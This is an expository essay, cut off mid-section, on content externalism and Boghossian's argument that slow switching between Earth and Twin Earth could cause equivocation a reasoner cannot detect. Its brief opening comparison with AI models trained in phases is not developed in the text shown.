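# Content externalism and undetected equivocation in reasoning, in human thinkers and in AI models trained in phases

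## Validity, equivocation and the idea that content depends on the environment

Content externalism, also called anti-individualism, is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. According to internalism, the opposing view, content depends only on properties of the thinker's body, such as the brain. Externalism is the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, but it raises a problem about reasoning. If externalism is true, a change of surroundings could alter the content of a person's thoughts without the person noticing, and they might then use one word for two different things within a single argument. Paul Boghossian argued in 1992 that a thinker in this position could not find the mistake by reflection, however careful.

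A similar question arises for language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) used to turn an input text into a prediction. Developers train a model in phases, updating its weights on a different body of data in each phase. They start with pretraining on a vast, general collection of text. They may then continue pretraining on newer or more specialised text, and then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. The weights carry over from phase to phase, but the data change, and a word that occurs in two bodies of data may not stand for the same thing in both.

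### Validity and a pun

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Logicians look for validity in an argument's form. *Unsafe reasoning* (Faria, 2009) gives a simple example: Laura is Canadian, Laura is blonde, so Laura is a blonde Canadian. If *a* stands for Laura, *F* for "is Canadian" and *G* for "is blonde", the premises are *Fa* and *Ga*. It follows that something is both *F* and *G*, written ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx). We can see this without knowing anything about Canada or hair, because the inference is valid for any name and any pair of predicates.

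The inference is valid only if the name denotes the same person in both premises. If the first premise is about one Laura and the second about another, the premises have the form *Fa* and *Gb*, and it doesn't follow that anything is both *F* and *G*. An inference that fails because a word or concept changes its content between steps commits the fallacy of equivocation. Reasoning is univocal when every repeated word or concept keeps its content throughout.

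Most equivocations are no more dangerous than a pun. The word "rabbit", as the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, remarks, can mean a certain animal or a coward. So someone might argue:

- Every rabbit has long ears.
- Henry is a rabbit.
- So Henry has long ears.

The standard way to handle such words, as Putnam describes it, is to treat each sense as a separate word with an invisible subscript. With the subscripts written in, the premises are that every rabbit₁ has long ears and that Henry is a rabbit₂, and nothing follows about Henry's ears. The argument only appeared to have the valid form "every *F* is *G*; *a* is *F*; so *a* is *G*", because its second premise uses a third predicate in place of *F*.

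Hardly anyone would fall for this. A speaker who knows both senses of "rabbit" need only ask herself which one she meant in each line, without looking at Henry or at a rabbit. According to Faria, a reasoner who equivocates in the ordinary way can in principle detect and repair the flaw without investigating the world.

The same holds for silent reasoning. A concept, here, is a mental item that has a content and combines with other concepts to form thoughts. A silent inference is valid in virtue of its form only if each concept it uses more than once has the same content each time. Externalists and internalists disagree about what fixes that content.

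### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Putnam's best-known argument for externalism uses a science-fiction example. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants even speak English. But the liquid in their lakes and taps, which they call "water", is a compound other than H₂O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. XYZ quenches thirst just as well as H₂O, and no one could tell the two apart at normal temperatures and pressures.

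In 1750, no chemist on either planet knows what their "water" is made of. Oscar lives on Earth and his double lives on Twin Earth, and the two are alike in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. (Strictly, they could not be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water, but philosophers ignore this as an accident of the example.) When Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when his double says it he refers to XYZ. Putnam assumes that the meaning of a word determines what it refers to. If so, the two men mean different things by "water", although nothing in their heads accounts for the difference.

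Putnam's account of how speakers use "water" is the main reason to accept his description of the case over the alternative, that the word was true of both liquids in 1750 and chemists later narrowed it. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" assumes that the liquid in it is the same as most of what other speakers in the community call "water". Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work. So an English speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet have corrected. Later chemists could correct it without changing what the word meant.

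Other philosophers soon extended Putnam's conclusion from words to thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) recounts. When Oscar says that water is delicious, he expresses a thought about water, while his double, saying the same words, expresses a thought about something else. The double's concept is usually called *twater*. It differs from the concept XYZ, because the double knows no chemistry and would no more say "XYZ is delicious" than Oscar would say "H₂O is delicious".

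The argument does not require examples involving natural substances. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, just as anyone else's does. Tyler Burge (1979) based his argument in *Individualism and the mental* on this kind of social dependence.

Burge imagines a patient who has many ordinary and mostly correct beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history and hearing and uttering the same words, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the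 one in his thigh. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the patient could not have acquired the concept of arthritis by learning it. He has a different concept, which philosophers have labelled *tharthritis*. The contents of his beliefs therefore differ between the two situations, only because the people around him use the word differently.

The patient's behaviour in the surgery supports this reading. He is surprised, gives up his view, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. If "arthritis" had meant whatever he privately took it to mean, he would have had nothing to retract. He could have told the doctor that they meant different things by the word. Instead he takes himself to have been wrong about arthritis, and he could have been wrong about it only if his belief was about arthritis.

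The words "chicory" and "endive" are a real example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they swap referents between American and British English. People without training cannot tell the two salad greens apart, so an American and a Briton who both say "chicory is delicious" may have the same things going on in their heads while praising different plants. Some philosophers reject the conclusion drawn from such cases, that content depends on the environment. Others accept it but hold that thoughts also have a second, "narrow" content that people who are internally identical share.

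### Slow switching

The difficulty about reasoning arises only when one person's surroundings change, whereas Oscar and his double each stay at home. Burge told the story of such a traveller in his 1988 paper "Individualism and Self-Knowledge", which Faria quotes at length. We can call the traveller Peter, as Boghossian does in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*.

Peter goes to sleep at home on Earth. While he sleeps, someone moves him to Twin Earth, and he wakes in a matching bed in a matching house, with no difference he could notice. On the first morning his word "water" still refers to H₂O, so when he thinks the glass by his bed contains water, he is wrong.

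But Peter stays, drinking XYZ, washing in it and talking about it with people who have never come across anything else. According to most externalists, his word eventually comes to refer to XYZ, and he acquires the concept twater. As in the original cases, the reasons are that he regularly applies the word to XYZ and shares it with a community that does the same. After forty years, it would be odd to insist that everything he says about the contents of his kettle is false. Burge doesn't specify how long the switch takes. He requires only that Peter stay long enough to acquire the local concepts, which is why philosophers call the switch slow.

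In Burge's full version, the traveller moves back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth for decades. Someone then tells him about the moves and asks which periods he spent on each planet. He cannot say, even by comparing his memories, because the periods on Twin Earth seem to him exactly like the periods at home. Externalists disagree about what happens to his old concept. Some hold that he keeps it alongside the new one and uses the same word for both (cohabitation), and others that the new one replaces it (replacement).

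If Burge is right about the role of the community, then, as Boghossian observes, people who drift between groups with different linguistic norms will undergo much the same change as people moved between planets. An American who settles in London and goes on ordering endive may be an example, since the word usually names a different vegetable there.

### What reflection can settle

Philosophers usually frame the question of what Peter could find out for himself in terms of a priori knowledge, but in this debate they use the term unusually widely. In the familiar sense, set out in Boghossian and Peacocke's *Introduction*, a proposition is a priori if someone can know it to be true without any justification from the character of experience, as with the rules of logic and the theorems of arithmetic. In the debate about externalism, knowledge counts as a priori if the thinker has it without a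 concerted empirical investigation of the external world, so what people know about their own minds by introspection qualifies too. Another label is knowledge "from the armchair", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* define as knowledge by means other than the five senses. The wide sense suits this subject because checking an inference for equivocation takes both some logic and some knowledge of what one is thinking, though some philosophers dislike stretching the term this way.

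Burge argued that externalism does not threaten the simplest knowledge of that second sort, though it may at first seem to. On his view, Peter can know what he is thinking without analysing the liquid he has lived among, even though his thought is about water only because of that liquid. Nobody can make the judgment "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, since the thought is part of the judgment. The judgment is therefore true whenever anyone makes it, and Burge called such judgments self-verifying. They remain true after slow switching, because after his long stay Peter's sentence attributes a twater thought to him, and he is having a twater thought.

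Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, pointed out that the guarantee does not extend to judgments about one's beliefs, desires or fears. A person can judge "I fear that writing requires concentration" without having that fear. The guarantee also does not cover past thoughts, even those from a moment ago. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" may be false, because the earlier thought is not part of the later judgment. Other critics doubt that a self-verifying judgment amounts to knowledge if the thinker cannot rule out that the thought is a twater thought. A common reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, is that ordinary people may ignore this possibility, much as they ignore the possibility of counterfeit coins where there are none around.

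Even if Burge is right on every disputed point and Peter knows what he is thinking at each moment, Peter may not know whether two of his thoughts have the same content. Suppose he still has both concepts, and thinks first of the lake he swam in as a child on Earth, then of the glass in front of him on Twin Earth. Each time he adds a self-verifying judgment, and each judgment is true. But he uses the word "water" in both thoughts, and they would seem the same to him whether or not their contents differed.

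Boghossian (1989) draws a comparison with an imaginary currency in which all coins have the same metal, size and design, and a coin's value depends only on which mint struck it. Looking at a coin would not reveal its value, and looking at two side by side would not reveal whether they were worth the same.

Peter lacks what philosophers call comparative knowledge of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that externalists should concede that no one can tell a water content from a twater content by reflection alone. This concession may matter little to whether people know their own minds, since self-verifying judgments survive it, but it matters more for inference. The step from *Fa* and *Ga* to the conclusion that something is both *F* and *G* depends on *a* having the same content in both premises, and a thinker who knows each premise might still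 not know that it does. Burge himself later wrote, in a passage that Faria quotes, that slow switching bears on "any reasoning that takes place over time, hence any reasoning". Boghossian's argument against externalism depends on whether a thinker can always tell a priori that two thoughts differ in content.

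## Boghossian's argument that externalism hides invalid reasoning

Boghossian's name for the view that a thinker can always tell is the transparency of mental content. In *The Transparency of Mental Content* (1994) he divided it into two theses:

- Transparency of sameness: if two of a thinker's thoughts have the same content, the thinker must be able to know a priori that they do.
- Transparency of difference: if two of a thinker's thoughts have different contents, the thinker must be able to know a priori that they do.

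"Thoughts" here are single episodes of thinking. A person who thinks at breakfast and again at lunch that water is wet has had two thoughts with the same content. Boghossian later adopted a more careful wording from the philosophers Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, which applies only to thoughts a person is consciously having now, while their introspection is working normally. Someone who has forgotten what she meant yesterday, or who has a high fever, is therefore not a counterexample.

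Boghossian argues that externalism makes it possible to take one concept for two, which would violate the transparency of sameness, and to take two concepts for one, which would violate the transparency of difference. His main argument concerns difference, because someone who equivocates without noticing takes two concepts for one.

### Peter and the tenor

Peter, an opera lover, once saw Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo in New Zealand, and never forgot it. Years later someone moves him to Twin Earth without his knowledge. Twin Earth has a great tenor of its own, who looks and sounds just like Pavarotti and has the same name. Peter reads this man's interviews, buys his albums and goes to hear him. In time Peter's word "Pavarotti", when he talks about the local opera, comes to refer to Twin Pavarotti. The day after a concert he reasons as follows:

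- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
- So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

Boghossian introduced this example in 1992. Pérez Otero (2010) quotes Boghossian's verdict in *El debate entre externistas e internistas acerca de la racionalidad inferencial* that the premises are true, the conclusion is false, and Peter is in principle unable to detect the equivocation that connects them.

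Let *p* stand for Pavarotti, *t* for Twin Pavarotti, *s* for yesterday's singer and *F* for "once swam in Lake Taupo". Peter takes his argument to have the valid form *Fp*; *s* = *p*; so *Fs*. But his memory is of Pavarotti, the man on Earth, while his judgment about the concert concerns Twin Pavarotti. His actual argument is therefore *Fp*; *s* = *t*; so *Fs*, which is invalid.

The general argument behind the story has six steps:

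1. The content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history (externalism).
2. So after a long enough stay on Twin Earth, Peter's thoughts about what he finds there have the same contents as the thoughts of the people around him.
3. His memories of Earth keep their old contents. He now has two concepts under one word, and does not know it (cohabitation).
4. He can combine a memory of Earth with a judgment about his present surroundings in one argument. The word that appears in both premises then contributes two different contents, and the argument is invalid.
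5. The two thoughts seem to him to contain the same concept, and only information about his travels could correct this impression.
6. So if externalism is true, a thinker can reason invalidly in a very simple case and be unable to discover it a priori.

This conclusion conflicts with what Boghossian calls the a priority of our logical abilities, the idea that people can know a priori whether an inference they are making is valid. Pérez Otero points out that this idea is demanding. Knowing a priori which forms of argument are valid is a more modest ability. Peter still has it and could pass any logic examination, but he cannot tell whether the argument he is going through has one of the forms he knows to be valid. Boghossian accepts the distinction and does not claim that externalism threatens the modest ability.

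Burge's self-verifying judgments do not help Peter either, since he can make one for each premise and still not learn that the premises are about different men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* gives this as the reason for suspecting that such judgments amount to only a "hollow" kind of self-knowledge. People want to know their own thoughts partly so that they can check whether some thoughts are good reasons for others.

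Externalists who resist the argument mostly dispute step 3 or step 4. Boghossian's case for cohabitation appeals to how we would naturally describe Peter. If he remembers standing by a lake on Earth, we would naturally say that he is thinking of water. It would be strange to say that he is thinking of twater, a liquid he had not yet encountered at the time.

However, Boghossian himself notices something odd about crediting Peter with both concepts. Someone who has two concepts can normally combine them at will. For example, anyone with the concepts coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond. Peter cannot deliberately ask whether water is twater, because he believes he has only one concept there. Boghossian leaves open what this shows. People may be able to have a concept without being able to use it freely. Or Peter may not have both concepts, in which case step 3 is false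 and the argument against externalism fails.

### Why the liquid matters more than the singer

Peter can make the same mistake about water. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, has him remember a lake on Earth while he looks at one on Twin Earth:

- There was water in that lake.
- There is water in this lake.
- So there is water in both lakes.

Each premise is true, because the memory is about water and the perception is about twater. The conclusion is false whichever concept it contains, since neither liquid is in both lakes.

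In another version, Peter reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore once got wet. *Dangerous Liaisons* (de Sá Pereira, 2019) gives the form Peter takes this argument to have as ∀x(Fx → Gx); *Fa*; so *Ga*, where *F* is "floats on water", *G* is "gets wet" and *a* is Pavarotti. But *F* means different things in the two premises. The generalisation comes from Peter's present life and is about floating on twater, while the memory is about floating on water. A rule about people who float on twater does not cover a man who floated on water. This time the conclusion happens to be true, so even if Peter could check it with Pavarotti, he would find nothing to make him suspect his reasoning.

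In *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"* (2014), Boghossian explains that he was always much more interested in general terms such as "water" than in names. Many philosophers had already given up on transparency for names, because Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* had persuaded them that a name's meaning is simply the person or thing it stands for. If this view, called Millianism after John Stuart Mill, is correct, it is no surprise that people can fail to notice when a name changes its meaning, because they can fail to notice when one person has taken another's place.

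An externalist could also limit the problem if it affected only names. We already ignore some beliefs when we judge how rational people are. Someone who doesn't realise she has seen the same apple twice may believe of it both that it is wholesome and that it is not, and nobody thinks her irrational. Philosophers call such beliefs *de re*, meaning that they are about a particular thing however the thinker conceives of it. An externalist could treat all beliefs involving names this way and leave them out when assessing rationality. Boghossian thinks this would have drawbacks but might be worth considering, since most of science can do without proper names. But science can't do without general terms, and if the externalist excluded beliefs involving those as well, there would be nothing left to assess.

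The water version therefore tests externalism about concepts, which are ways of thinking about things rather than the things themselves. Everyone agrees that what a thought refers to depends on the world. Even the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that an expression's "sense" determines its reference, would have said that the reference also depends on which object fits the sense. Burge's surprising claim, as Boghossian reads him, was that the sense itself depends on the environment.

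Boghossian also makes two assumptions that an externalist could reject. One is that there are facts about what Peter is thinking that do not depend on who is describing him or why. The other is that contents consist of ways of thinking about things. Boghossian himself says the puzzle arises from combining these assumptions with externalism, so an opponent willing to give up one of them, as Robert Stalnaker is, can keep externalism.

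### One pianist taken for two

Kripke devised the standard example of a failure of sameness. A man, also called Peter, hears Ignacy Paderewski play the piano and comes to believe that Paderewski is a great pianist. Later he hears Paderewski, who was also prime minister of Poland, speak at a political rally. Peter is sure that no politician could be a great musician, so he assumes that the pianist and the politician are two men with the same surname, and concludes that Paderewski the politician is not a great pianist.

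If the meaning of a name is just its bearer, he now believes something of the form *Ta* and also ¬*Ta*, "it is not the case that *Ta*". These beliefs contradict each other, but he could never discover this just by examining them. De Sá Pereira explains that a follower of Frege can avoid attributing this contradiction to him. On the Fregean view, he has two ways of thinking of Paderewski, one from the concert and one from the rally, so his beliefs have the form *Ta*₁ and ¬*Ta*₂, which do not contradict each other.

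Frege's approach does not solve the externalist's problem, however. Boghossian gives an example that he credits to Brian Loar. A boy named Paul learns the French word "chat" from his nanny without ever seeing a cat, and she teaches him that all chats have tails. He then visits cousins in England who own a tailless Manx cat, and learns to say that not all cats have tails. Paul intends to use each word as competent speakers do. On Burge's view, that is enough for both words to express the concept cat, as it was enough for the patient who misunderstood "arthritis". So Paul contradicts himself, and he needs outside information, such as a dictionary or a trip to France, to find out. The example involves a general term, so the externalist cannot dismiss it as a peculiarity of names.

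People who take one concept for two will also reject valid inferences. In *Anti-Individualism and Transparency*, Bozickovic imagines a woman looking at a harbour where a large building hides the middle of a ship. She thinks the bow on the left and the stern on the right belong to different ships. She thinks "this ship is an aircraft carrier" when she looks left and "this ship is British" when she looks right, but she will not conclude that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. If "this ship" has the same content in both thoughts because both come from the same ship, she is refusing a trivially valid step.

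The woman at the harbour can fairly be defended as having only missed an inference, since nobody has to draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. This defence is weaker for Paul, who holds two contradictory beliefs.

### Lacking information and mishandling it

So far the argument shows that externalism and transparency conflict. It counts against externalism only if there is a good reason to keep transparency. Boghossian's reason has to do with rationality. In 2015 he restated the problem as three propositions that cannot all be true:

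- A rational person is able, by introspection alone, to avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies.
- Peter is unable to avoid them by introspection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

Replies to Boghossian differ over which proposition to reject. Stephen Schiffer, Burge and Tye (in 1998) denied that Peter commits a fallacy. Roy Sorensen and Faria denied that he is fully rational. Sainsbury and Tye (in 2012) denied that a rational person must be able to avoid such fallacies. Boghossian himself suspects that externalism is at fault, since without it there would be no reason to say that Peter commits a fallacy.

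To defend the claim about rational people, Boghossian first distinguishes lacking information about the world from mishandling the information one has. We call people irrational only when they mishandle information.

Suppose that during the night a scientist removes someone's brain, puts it in a vat and supplies it with ordinary experiences. In the morning the victim believes that he is in his kitchen. He is wrong about this and nearly everything else around him, but he is responding sensibly to the information he has. If he suddenly became convinced that he was a brain in a vat, his belief would be true but irrational.

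Boghossian contrasts cases like this with that of a pundit shown on an American satirical programme. While attacking dependence on the state, the pundit said that he had once lived on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. He could have seen what was wrong with this just by thinking about what he had said, without learning any more facts.

A person can handle information correctly while holding false beliefs, and even while holding inconsistent beliefs, meaning beliefs that cannot all be true. It may take a chemist to discover that two beliefs are inconsistent. For example, "Water boils at 100 degrees" and "H₂O does not boil at 100 degrees" are inconsistent, but a person who had never learned that water is H₂O could accept both and be perfectly rational.

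A contradiction is a special kind of inconsistency, in which one thought is the negation of the other. "Water boils at 100 degrees" and "water does not boil at 100 degrees" contradict each other. On the traditional view, a rational person can fail to notice an inconsistency, but will not knowingly hold two thoughts that contradict each other in this simple way. (Boghossian restricts the claim to simple cases, since anyone can overlook a contradiction buried in a long formula.)

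The distinction holds only if people can tell when one thought is the negation of another, which requires telling whether the rest of the thought is the same. If this took empirical research, they might also need empirical research to discover that they had contradicted themselves, and a contradiction could result from missing information, just like any other inconsistency. Similarly, to avoid a simple fallacy when making an inference, a person must be able to tell whether the same concept appears in both premises.

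Frege's theory guarantees that people can do this, because he used rationality to define sameness of sense. Two expressions have the same sense only if no rational person could accept a statement containing one while rejecting the same statement with the other in its place. On this definition, two thoughts that a rational person treats as compatible are not contradictory.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps show how much of the difficulty comes from externalism. A scientist in 1750 might have reasonably denied that water is H₂O. Externalists can call this scientist ignorant rather than illogical, because they need not accept that "water" and "H₂O" have the same content. If the contents were the same, the scientist would have denied that water is itself. Most who speak of a concept twater distinguish it from the concept XYZ, and they can distinguish the concept water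 from the concept H₂O for the same reason. The scientist's belief is then necessarily false but not a contradiction. This defense is harder to apply to Peter, because he uses only one word and believes that he has only one concept.

Some of Boghossian's opponents agree with him that any adequate theory of content must distinguish errors of reasoning from errors of fact. Stalnaker, a thoroughgoing externalist, is one of them, and he denies only that externalism conflates the two. But Boghossian describes a traditional way of drawing the distinction, and his argument does not rule out drawing it differently. He acknowledged this in 1994, when he wrote of the reconstruction that would follow if we gave up transparency. An externalist who draws the distinction differently has to explain what being rational consists in, if it does not include an ability to avoid the simplest fallacies.

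### People who have never been switched

The claim that externalism and transparency conflict does not depend on anyone having visited Twin Earth. The transparency of difference is a thesis about any two thoughts of any thinker, so a single possible exception refutes it. Such an exception does not show how much ordinary reasoning is at risk.

Peter believes that his inference about the two lakes is valid. His belief is false, and nobody can know something false, so he does not know that the inference is valid. This result does not depend on a particular theory of knowledge.

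Suppose that Peter has a sister who has never left Earth. She remembers one lake on Earth, looks at another and concludes that both contain water. Her inference is valid, and she believes that it is. A critic may deny that she knows this a priori, on the grounds that everything would seem the same to her if someone had moved her to Twin Earth years ago. To reach that conclusion, the critic needs a further premise about how knowledge relates to the possibility of error.

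One such premise is that people know something only if they can rule out every way they might be wrong. On that premise, Peter's sister doesn't know that her inference is valid, but nobody knows that they have hands either, since nobody can rule out being a brain in a vat. A more moderate premise is that a possible error prevents knowledge only if it could easily have happened. If there is no Twin Earth and nobody is moving people around at night, Peter's sister could not easily have been wrong, and she knows that her inference is valid.

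But switching may be less remote than the science-fiction cases suggest. Boghossian writes that if Burge is right about the role of the community, cohabitation "would arise all the time". For example, the American in London may express two concepts with the word "endive". She may then remember that her mother grew endive, see endive in a shop, and wrongly conclude that the shop sells what her mother grew. Many people who have not made this mistake could easily have made it, and on the moderate premise they might therefore lack some knowledge about their own reasoning.

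Everyday cases are less serious than Peter's in one respect. The American would not discover her mistake by reflection, but a greengrocer could correct her, or she could look the word up. No one Peter meets on Twin Earth knows that he came from elsewhere. Social externalism therefore makes undetected equivocation more common, but also easier to correct by asking other people.

### Whether internalists can do better

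If content depended only on what is inside Peter, moving him to Twin Earth would not change it. This is the attraction of narrow content, the kind that internally identical people share. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers and Gabriel Segal are among the philosophers who have developed accounts of it. Boghossian suggested in 2014 that it might help to classify Peter's thoughts in a narrow, "syntactic" way, roughly by the mental words in them and not by what those words refer to. Validity would then depend on how the mental words are arranged. Peter uses the same mental word for what he remembers and what he sees, so his inference is valid in this narrow sense, and we can understand why a rational person accepts it.

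This does not excuse every bad argument. Someone who falls for the argument about Henry the rabbit uses one sound for two concepts that she can tell apart, so her argument is invalid in the narrow sense as well.

But narrow validity, unlike ordinary validity, does not guarantee that an argument with true premises has a true conclusion. If "water" in Peter's mind refers to H₂O when he remembers and to XYZ when he looks, his argument about the lakes is narrowly valid but has true premises and a false conclusion. Narrow validity may still be a good measure of how well Peter reasons. Boghossian admits that the approach has problems.

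Pérez Otero argues that internalists are in at least as much trouble over Peter as externalists are. He works through six things that an internalist could say about the name "Pavarotti", and finds fault with each of them:

| What an internalist could say about "Pavarotti" | Is Peter's inference valid? | Pérez Otero's objection |
|---|---|---|
| It refers to a kind of fusion of the two singers | Yes, and the conclusion is true | This requires a bizarre view of what a singer is |
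| It covers both singers, as "jade" covers the minerals jadeite and nephrite | Yes, with a false premise, if "is Pavarotti" states an identity; otherwise no | A name for one person does not work like "jade" |
| It has one meaning, but its referent varies with the context | No | Peter cannot detect the error, and names do not work this way |
| It always refers to whoever it referred to when Peter first used it | Yes, but it is false that yesterday's singer is Pavarotti | Natural languages may contain no expressions of this kind |
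| Its referent varies with the context, but Peter's intention to think of one person keeps it fixed within an argument | Yes, with the same false premise | Names do not vary in this way, and Boghossian rejected the same device when externalists proposed it |
| It has two contents, which differ because of something inside Peter | No, but Peter could find this out by reflection | It is hard to say what the inner difference could be |

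His example of a phrase whose referent varies with context is "the president of the United States". Someone could argue that the president of the United States was once assassinated in a theatre, that the politician I heard yesterday is the president of the United States, and that the politician I heard yesterday was therefore once assassinated in a theatre. The phrase has the same meaning throughout and both premises are true, but the conclusion is absurd because the phrase refers to a different person in each premise. Giving "Pavarotti" or "water" a constant narrow meaning is therefore not enough to make Peter's argument valid in the ordinary sense.

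Pérez Otero thinks that an internalist would do best to look for an inner difference between Peter's two uses of the name. But most externalists could appeal to any such difference too, because they hold that content depends partly on the environment and can accept that inner factors also contribute. Only a strict Millian, who holds that a name's whole meaning is its bearer, would have to reject that explanation. Pérez Otero concludes that Peter's case is a problem for every theory of content, and makes the stronger claim that externalists have the better range of solutions.

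Boghossian replied to a later English version of Pérez Otero's paper. He granted that every theory of concepts has to deal with the problem, but did not accept that internalists are worse placed than externalists to do so. He also complained that Pérez Otero had concentrated on a name.

This complaint has some force, because several of the objections in the table are much weaker for "water" than for "Pavarotti". It is absurd to suppose that "Pavarotti" stands for two men at once, but Pérez Otero himself allows that "water" might cover two liquids, as "jade" covers two minerals. On that reading, Peter's conclusion that there is water in both lakes is true, and his inference is valid in the ordinary sense. It also implies that Putnam was wrong about Twin Earth, which internalists already believe.

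Faria (2015), in *Inferential Rationality and Internalistic Scarecrows* (*Manuscrito*), objects that no sensible internalist would say any of the six things. He thinks they all concede too much to externalism about how moving to another planet can change what a name refers to. On his view, an internalist should say that Peter's word "Pavarotti" refers to the man on Earth both times. Peter has mistaken someone else for Pavarotti, so he has reasoned validly from the false premise that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti. Faria finds this no more mysterious than mistaking a lookalike for Hillary Clinton. The internalist doesn't need a special theory of names to say this. Even on Kripke's account, speakers who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from, and Peter still has that intention on Twin Earth.

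Faria is an externalist who thinks that Peter does equivocate, so his defence of internalism carries some weight. But it is more convincing if Peter's stay is short. After forty years, an internalist who follows this advice for "water" must say that Peter is wrong every time he says there is water in his kettle, unless the word also covers XYZ. That verdict becomes hard to believe after so long, which was the reason for thinking that Peter acquires a new concept.

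### What transparency would explain

In *The insignificance of transparency* (2015), Åsa Wikforss rejects the assumption, shared by both sides in this exchange, that it matters whether people can tell their concepts apart. In her summary of the paper in *Recent Papers and Manuscripts*, she accepts Boghossian's formulation of transparency as the only plausible one, but argues that transparency in this sense cannot play its expected role in judging whether people are rational or in explaining what they do. If she is right, a conflict with transparency does little harm to externalism, and internalism would not gain much by preserving transparency.

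Brie Gertler, in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, also thinks that the debate has concentrated too much on people's access to their thoughts. She thinks the disagreement is about whether external factors affect the rational relations between the thoughts themselves. We can apply her question to Peter and an internal duplicate who has never left Earth but goes through exactly the same steps inwardly. Could the difference in their histories mean that one man's premises support his conclusion while the other's do not? An externalist who says yes has to defend that answer whether or not the two men can know what they are thinking. So even if Boghossian is wrong about transparency, Peter's case may still be a problem for externalism.

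Internalists cannot take transparency for granted. Many of them identify a way of thinking about something with a mental vehicle, an item in the mind that carries content much as ink on a page does. In a popular version of this view, the vehicles are mental files, in which people collect what they take to be information about a single thing. The man who heard Paderewski twice would have one file for the pianist and another for the politician.

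But how many files a person has open is a fact about how the mind is organised, and introspection may not reveal it. In *The transparency of mental vehicles*, Murez argues that this threatens transparency even if externalism is false. He proposes keeping transparency as an open empirical hypothesis, which does not require people to have introspective access to their files and which cognitive science may confirm or refute. The same uncertainty affects Boghossian's syntactic notion of validity. If Peter's inference is valid because the same mental word occurs in both premises, whether he can know this depends on how well people can keep track of their mental words, and reflection alone may not settle that.

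## The response that no equivocation takes place

An externalist who wants to defend Peter's rationality can deny that he commits a fallacy. Perhaps his word "water" has the same content throughout his inference, whatever content it has on other occasions. His conclusion is still false, but because he starts from a false premise, and a rational person can have false beliefs. Faria calls such replies "exculpating moves" because they clear the reasoner of a logical error.

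One of Faria's examples makes the replies easy to compare. Peter grew up on Earth and has since lived on Twin Earth for decades, without knowing that he moved. He reasons:

- I played in water as a child.
- This glass is full of water.
- So this glass holds the liquid I played in.

We can call the two premises the memory premise and the glass premise. Peter takes his argument to have the form *Fa*; *Ga*; so ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx), where *a* is a liquid, *F* is "I played in it as a child" and *G* is "it fills this glass". The argument about Laura has this form.

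The conclusion does not contain the word "water". Peter played in H₂O and the glass holds XYZ, so the conclusion is false whatever he means by "water". Anyone who calls Peter's inference valid must therefore find a premise that is not true. There are three main proposals:

- Replacement: Peter's new concept has displaced the old one even in his memories, so both premises are about twater.
- Inheritance: Peter has both concepts, but within an argument a repeated word takes its content from an earlier use, much as a pronoun does.
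- Fusion: Peter's two concepts have merged into one. It may stand for both liquids together, or for neither in particular.

The table sets these beside cohabitation, the view on which Boghossian's argument depends.

| View | The memory premise | The glass premise | Is the inference valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohabitation | About water; true | About twater; true | No |
| Replacement | About twater; false | About twater; true | Yes |
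| Inheritance, starting from the memory | About water; true | About water; false | Yes |
| Inheritance, starting from the glass | About twater; false | About twater; true | Yes |
| Fusion, with reference to both liquids together | About water and twater; false | About water and twater; false | Yes |
| Fusion, with indeterminate reference | About neither liquid in particular; neither definitely true nor definitely false | About neither liquid in particular; neither definitely true nor definitely false | Yes, if we interpret "water" the same way in both premises |

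In all but the last row, calling the inference valid moves the error from Peter's logic to a definite false premise.

### Replacement

Michael Tye defended replacement in 1998. Peter Ludlow had already argued that the function of memory is to supply information about past episodes in terms that suit the present environment, not to record contents. Philosophers call the view Orwellian, after the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which officials keep rewriting the past.

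Tye's main argument, as de Sá Pereira (2016) presents it in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, is that people defer to their community and its experts about what "water" applies to. If someone asks Peter what he means by the word, he will point to a tap or a lake, and everything he can point to is XYZ. The experts he would defer to will also identify XYZ. He would surely answer the same way if asked while talking about his childhood. Burge would have difficulty rejecting this argument, because the arthritis patient got his concept through deference.

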